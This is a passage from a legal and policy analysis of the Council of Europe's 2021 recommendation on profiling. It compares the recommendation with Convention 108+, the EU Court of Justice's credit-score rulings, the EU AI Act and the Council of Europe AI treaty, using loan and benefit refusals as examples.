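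Günther and colleagues show that the same methods do become informative if the bank also discloses that its model is simple or changes only gradually, or that the explanation holds for similar applicants. Principle 5.1 asks for information about the model, which could include such a disclosure, but a bank might think a list of factors is enough.

Even checking whether an explanation accurately describes how a model reached its answer is difficult. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, showed that standard tests can rank the same explanations in opposite order. One test keeps only the facts that the explanation cites and checks whether the model gives the same answer. Another removes those facts and checks whether the answer weakens. Suppose an applicant has missed payments and a low income, either of which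 is enough for a refusal. An explanation that cites only the missed payments passes the first test and fails the second. They also examined the notices that American lenders must send to people they refuse, and found that a notice's purpose settles only some of the choices between tests. The ministers did not say which test an explanation must pass to be "meaningful".

The bank could avoid most of these problems by using a simpler model, but it might lose accuracy. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) uses as its baseline a 2015 comparison of 41 methods, in which models that combine many others gained three to five points on a standard measure, meaning they correctly ordered three to five more of every 100 random pairs of a defaulter and a good payer. But *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) describes a method that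 uses a complex model to pick out the most important data and then trains a readable model on them. This can cut the number of inputs by more than 80% without losing accuracy. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) points out that even transparent rules become hard to follow as they multiply.

If a simpler model is less accurate, some of the harm would fall on people like our applicant. A bank using a complex model might wrongly refuse 450 people and be unable to tell them why, while a bank using a simple one might wrongly refuse 500 but give each a clear reason. Poullet and Frénay accepted that even the developer may be unable to make some models intelligible, and said the controller should then provide all the information it has. The adopted text contains no such allowance. Taken literally, principle 5.1 means that a bank should not refuse loans using a model it can't explain, although the ministers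 never said so directly.

### People who claim benefits

Suppose the same person applies for a benefit, and a public authority's software recommends refusing it. Under principle 9.6, the authority needs a clear, foreseeable and accessible basis in domestic law. The profiling must pursue a legitimate aim and be limited to what is necessary and proportionate for that aim.

The claimant also gets more information than the bank's customer does. The authority should publish a plain-language explanation of its model without being asked. Under principle 9.9, individuals and "legitimate associations" should have access to an explanation of each decision, "notwithstanding any technical or legal arguments". The authority therefore could not use a supplier's trade secret claim or the model's complexity as a reason to refuse. It should also pass these requirements on to its suppliers. An association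 that compares many decisions might find a pattern that no single claimant could see.

A plain explanation can still be unhelpful. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V (2026) had 20 language models explain refusals under seven sets of rules, three of them for American benefits. In one case, a family was ineligible for public housing both because it had too many assets and because it owned a home. The model mentioned only the assets, so if the family reduced them and applied again, the authority would still refuse it because of the home. Depending on the model, 23% to 99% of the explanations gave enough of the reasons for the person to be able to change the outcome. Prompting the models to give every reason helped.

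These were fixed rules that anyone could read, so opaque models didn't cause the failure. The explanation the family received was true and in plain language, and an authority could argue that it satisfied principle 9.9, which doesn't mention what a claimant could do differently. Authorities would do better to list every reason for a refusal.

States can restrict the rights in sections 3, 4 and 5 of the recommendation, which include the lawful grounds, the duty to inform, and the rights to object and to an explanation. Principle 6.1 allows this for national security, defence, public safety and the other grounds listed in Article 11 of Convention 108+. The 2010 recommendation already required restrictions to have a basis in law and be necessary in a democratic society. They must now also be proportionate and respect the essence of fundamental rights. Principle 6.2 allows lighter restrictions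 for archives, research and statistics where there is no recognisable risk to people's rights.

If the authority restricts a claimant's rights, it should tell them so and give its reasons. It may withhold the reasons if giving them would defeat the purpose of the restriction, for example by warning someone under investigation, but it should then explain how to challenge the restriction.

Principle 6.1 does not mention section 9, which contains the special duties of public authorities. On a literal reading, a state investigating fraud could suspend a claimant's right to an explanation under principle 5.7 but would still owe the claimant one under principle 9.9. This may be an oversight. Poullet and Frénay had wanted to exempt the search for fraudsters from the stricter transparency rules for public bodies, and publishing how a government's fraud model works does make it easier to evade.

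### What supervisory authorities can do

Neither the loan applicant nor the claimant can check whether an explanation is honest. According to *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), earlier research showed that someone can hide a biased model behind harmless-looking SHAP and LIME explanations. To detect this, an outsider has to examine the model itself. Under principle 8.3, companies can't use trade secrets to stop a supervisory authority from doing so. States may also require controllers to notify the authority of high-risk profiling and to give it their documents on request. The new text leaves out a stronger option that states had under the 2010 text, a check by the authority before the profiling began.

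The authority's remit should also extend to collective and societal risks (principle 8.5), and associations should be able to complain on behalf of a group or in the general interest (principle 8.6). This is the recommendation's most direct response to Poullet's worry about groups. If a bank's score turns down most people from one housing estate, a residents' association could complain without anyone having to show that their own refusal was a mistake.

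In the 2019 draft, authorities could respond to group complaints only with recommendations. The experts thought authorities might lack the power to impose penalties until states gave them a wider remit. The ministers added sanctions "where appropriate", but an authority can still impose only those its national law allows.

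## Legal weight, relation to Convention 108+ and use since 2021

Because the recommendation is not binding, its effect depends on what each government does with it.

### What governments agreed to

In 2010 the Council of Europe's ministers called on governments to "apply" the appendix to their recommendation, but in 2021 they asked them only to "take into account" the new principles. If a finance ministry studies principle 5.7 but leaves the law unchanged because it decides that explaining every refusal would cost banks too much, it has taken the principle into account without applying it. Neither verb creates a legal obligation, so the change mainly affects campaigners, who will find it harder to accuse a government of ignoring the text. The weaker wording may also explain why the published 2021 text contains no reservation like the one the United Kingdom made in 2010.

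The Committee of Ministers took a firmer position on companies in 2021 than in 2010. In 2010 it wanted governments to encourage codes of conduct and other kinds of self-regulation. Under the 2021 recommendation, governments should ensure that companies involved in profiling comply with the applicable laws and "fulfil their responsibilities to respect human rights".

Under principle 2.5, states should encourage "privacy by design", which means that anyone who builds a profiling system plans for privacy from the start. The Council of Europe overstated this in the news item announcing the recommendation, where it wrote that states should make privacy by design legally binding.

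The 2021 recommendation does not ask governments to report what they have done in response and sets no date for a review, although Article 15.b of the Council of Europe's Statute, the legal basis for recommendations, allows the ministers to request such reports. The Council of Europe's *Work Programme for the Period 2026-2029* (2025) lists the Consultative Committee's plans, which include guidelines on neuroscience and on large language models but no work on the profiling recommendation.

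Readers also have less help interpreting the 2021 recommendation than they had with the 2010 one, because the Council of Europe does not appear to have published an explanatory memorandum for it. The Council did publish one for Recommendation CM/Rec(2021)6, on people accused or convicted of sexual offences, which the ministers' deputies had on their agenda two weeks earlier. The 2010 memorandum is still useful for principles that have barely changed, and Poullet and Frénay's report explains many of the new ideas. But the two experts were defending their own proposals, so their report can't settle what the ministers meant by wording they later added or changed.

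### How it compares with Convention 108+

Ministers agreed the text of the Council of Europe's modernised treaty, *Convention 108 Plus*, at Elsinore in Denmark in May 2018. It applies to the processing of personal data in general, so it covers profiling without mentioning it by name. The treaty's official explanatory report gives the example of credit scoring, where applicants should be able to learn the logic behind a decision as well as the decision itself.

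| Subject | Convention 108+ | 2021 recommendation | Which gives more protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special categories of data | Article 6: the law must contain safeguards | Principles 3.13 and 3.14: the data must also be necessary | Recommendation |
| Automated decisions | Article 9: the person's views must count, unless a law authorises the decision | Principle 5.5: a right to object, except where a law or a contract is the basis | Possibly the treaty |
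| Reasoning | Article 9: people can learn it on request | Principles 5.1 and 5.7: people must be able to understand the decision | Recommendation |
| Impact and design | Article 10: controllers examine the likely impact beforehand and design the processing to reduce risks | Principle 7.9: controllers assess the impact regularly and document the training of models | Recommendation |
| Exceptions | Article 11: none to Article 6 or to the need for a lawful basis | Principle 6.1: possible for everything in sections 3, 4 and 5 | Treaty |
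| Supervision | Article 15: an independent authority deals with individuals' complaints | Principles 8.5 and 8.6: it also considers risks to groups and complaints from associations | Recommendation |

The recommendation goes furthest beyond Convention 108+ on groups and on models. Article 15 of the treaty requires authorities to deal with complaints from people whose data are at issue, but not from groups such as residents' associations. Under Article 10, a bank must be able to show that it complies with the treaty. To do so, it might need records of how it trained its model, but the treaty doesn't mention models. The treaty also lets states adapt the duties in Article 10 to the size of the controller, which principle 2.9 of the recommendation rules out for high-risk profiling.

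The contract exception in principle 5.5 has no counterpart in Article 9. The treaty gives people a right not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing "without having his or her views taken into consideration". The only exception is for a decision authorised by a law that also protects the person's interests. If a bank's software refuses one of the 500 good payers and no such law applies, Article 9 requires the bank to consider what the applicant says. Under principle 5.5, the bank can treat the decision as a step towards a contract and offer some other safeguard, since the ministers didn't specify which one.

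The gap may be small in practice. If the bank lets applicants give their side as its safeguard, it satisfies both texts. An applicant can also challenge the profiling before a qualified person under principle 5.8, which has no exception for contracts. But a government that copied only principle 5.5 into its law could fall short of the treaty.

The difference on exceptions has attracted less attention but could matter more. Convention 108 of 1981 allowed states to depart from its rules on sensitive data for purposes such as state security. Article 11 of Convention 108+ permits no exceptions to the equivalent rules in Article 6. Principle 6.1 of the recommendation still allows states to restrict all of section 3, including the rules on special categories of data. On a literal reading, a state could therefore let its police predict people's religious beliefs without the safeguards in principle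 3.14, as long as a law provided for this and it was necessary and proportionate. A state bound by Convention 108+ could not drop the safeguards.

### Ratification of the treaty

Convention 108+ does not yet fully bind any state because too few have ratified it. It was originally meant to take effect once every party to Convention 108 had ratified it. Ratification by all of them is now unlikely because they include Russia, which ceased to be a member of the Council of Europe in 2022. But since 11 October 2023, the treaty has needed only 38 ratifications to take effect among the states that ratify it.

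In June 2021, a few months before the ministers adopted the profiling recommendation, Convention 108+ had 11 ratifications. Governments had indicated that there would be 34 by October 2023, so the Council of Europe's *41st Plenary meeting Abridged Report* (2021) predicted that the treaty would not enter into force by then. Only 28 states had ratified it by that date. Three more did so in the following weeks, none in 2024, and Greece and Monaco in March 2025. Moldova became the 34th on 15 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *Republic of Moldova Becomes the 34th State to Ratify the Convention 108+* (2026). The monthly lists in the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026) show no further ratifications in June or from September to November.

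Only three states have ratified since the end of 2023. At that rate, the remaining four ratifications would take until about 2030. They could come sooner, because 13 states had signed but not ratified the treaty by late 2025. The European Commission has also promised to support EU member states in the process, according to the Council of Europe's *65th meeting of the bureau of the committee of convention 108* (2026).

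The recommendation relies on Convention 108+, which is not yet in force, for the special categories of data, the permitted exceptions and the supervisory authorities. A government can still copy these into its own law. But an applicant in a country that has not done so can't rely on the original 1981 treaty instead, because it contains no right concerning automated decisions.

Bulgaria, Cyprus, Estonia, Lithuania and Norway have declared that they already apply Convention 108+ provisionally. The GDPR applies in all five, so this makes little difference to people there. The GDPR also applies in 25 of the Council of Europe's other 41 member states. At least nine of the remaining 16, including Switzerland, Serbia and Armenia, have ratified Convention 108+. States must bring their laws into line with the treaty before ratifying it, so people in those nine countries may benefit even before it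 takes effect.

Once Convention 108+ enters into force, a committee of the parties will evaluate whether each state complies, using procedures set out in the treaty. The committee could use the recommendation as a guide to what Article 9 means for profiling. If the recommendation and the treaty conflict, as they may on contracts, the treaty would prevail.

### Evidence of use

There is little evidence so far that courts, regulators or legislatures have used the 2021 recommendation. The Consultative Committee's work programme for 2026 to 2029, which also reviews its work since 2022, mentions no example. The Council of Europe's *50th plenary meeting of the Committee of Convention 108 (T-PD)* (2026), a summary of the committee's June 2026 meeting, doesn't mention one either. This is weak evidence that nobody has used the recommendation, because governments don't have to report to the committee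 and a national court could cite it without the committee finding out.

Still, the 2010 text had a visible effect sooner. Within three years, the EU's data protection authorities were using it to propose a definition of profiling for the GDPR. The 2021 text was less needed, because by then the GDPR already applied in most Council of Europe member states. Since 2021, the EU's court and legislature have dealt with many of the same problems in rules that bind companies directly.

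### Credit scores at the EU Court of Justice

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if they have legal or similarly significant effects. It has exceptions for contracts, decisions authorised by law, and explicit consent. Two disputes about credit scores have clarified the restriction's scope and what companies have to explain.

The first concerned SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to pay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. A loan applicant who had been refused by a lender asked SCHUFA about the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. The applicant complained to the data protection authority in Hesse and, when it declined to act, went to court.

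On 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost every case. If only the lender's decision counted, the applicant could get no explanation, because SCHUFA would not have to give one and the lender would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

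Principle 5.6 of the recommendation already covered draft decisions, so the ministers had seen the same problem two years earlier. But the GDPR protects people more strongly, because the Court reads Article 22 as a prohibition, and a company needs an exception before it decides automatically. Under principle 5.5, the person has to object, and most of the 500 would probably never do so. The ruling leaves some doubt about lenders that treat a score as one factor among several, since the Court didn't say how much reliance on a score counts as drawing strongly on it.

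In the second case, a phone company in Austria refused a customer a mobile phone contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer asked how the assessment worked, and Dun & Bradstreet cited trade secrets to avoid giving details.

The Court ruled on 27 February 2025 that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Sending a complex formula would not be enough, because the explanation must be concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that a company might instead tell people how far different data would have changed the result.

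Günther and colleagues found explanations of this kind uninformative for a very broad class of models. A company would do better to add the main factors and some information about how the model behaves, such as whether a higher income can ever count against someone.

The Court required companies claiming trade secrets to hand the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. It also ruled out national laws that put trade secrets first as a general rule. Principle 5.7 offers a stronger guarantee on paper, because the person must always be able to understand the decision. But the recommendation lets the company judge its own claim to secrecy first, while the Court's procedure leaves that judgment to the authority or a court.

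In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 so that a company could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. Applicants would then no longer be able to argue that an employee could have read the file, an argument that principle 5.5 leaves open to them.

### The EU AI Act and the AI treaty

The EU's AI Act (2024) uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, but it places most of its duties on the companies that supply AI systems. Since 2 February 2025, it has banned the use of AI to predict, solely from a profile or from personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. The ban would cover Poullet's imaginary system for finding criminals among single chess players with red cars.

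The Act also lists high-risk uses, including credit scoring, recruitment and decisions on public benefits. A supplier can sometimes avoid the stricter rules by showing that its listed system poses no significant risk, for example because it only does a narrow clerical task, but not if the system profiles people. A music service is not on the list, however many listeners it has, but its size could make it high-risk under the recommendation.

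For high-risk systems, the Act fills two gaps in the recommendation. Suppliers must document how they developed and trained the system and give the buyer instructions, so a small bank doesn't depend on a large supplier's goodwill. They must also state the system's accuracy and how they measured it. The Act sets no minimum accuracy, but the bank could see whether a figure of 92% refers to all applicants or only to those it refuses.

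For most high-risk systems, people affected by a decision based on the system also have a right to a clear explanation of its role and the main elements of the decision. As under principle 5.7, this right applies even if an employee made the final decision. The Act's main duties on listed high-risk systems were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

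The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a treaty, opened for signature in September 2024. A committee that did preparatory work for it met four weeks after the ministers adopted the profiling recommendation. According to *The Council of Europe’s recommendation for a legal framework on AI*, a summary of the committee's proposals, the treaty would contain general rules and a separate instrument would cover profiling. The profiling recommendation, which isn't binding, is the closest thing to such an instrument.

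The treaty accordingly has no article on profiling, but it requires states to protect privacy and equality when AI is used, to manage risks, and to give people enough information to challenge decisions that significantly affect their human rights. The EU ratified it in May 2026, according to the Council of Europe, and Bosnia and Herzegovina did so on 28 October.

States that join the treaty must apply these rules to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, states can either apply the treaty's obligations or take "other appropriate measures" to address the risks. Someone refused a benefit by a public authority can therefore expect more from the treaty than someone refused a loan by a private bank.
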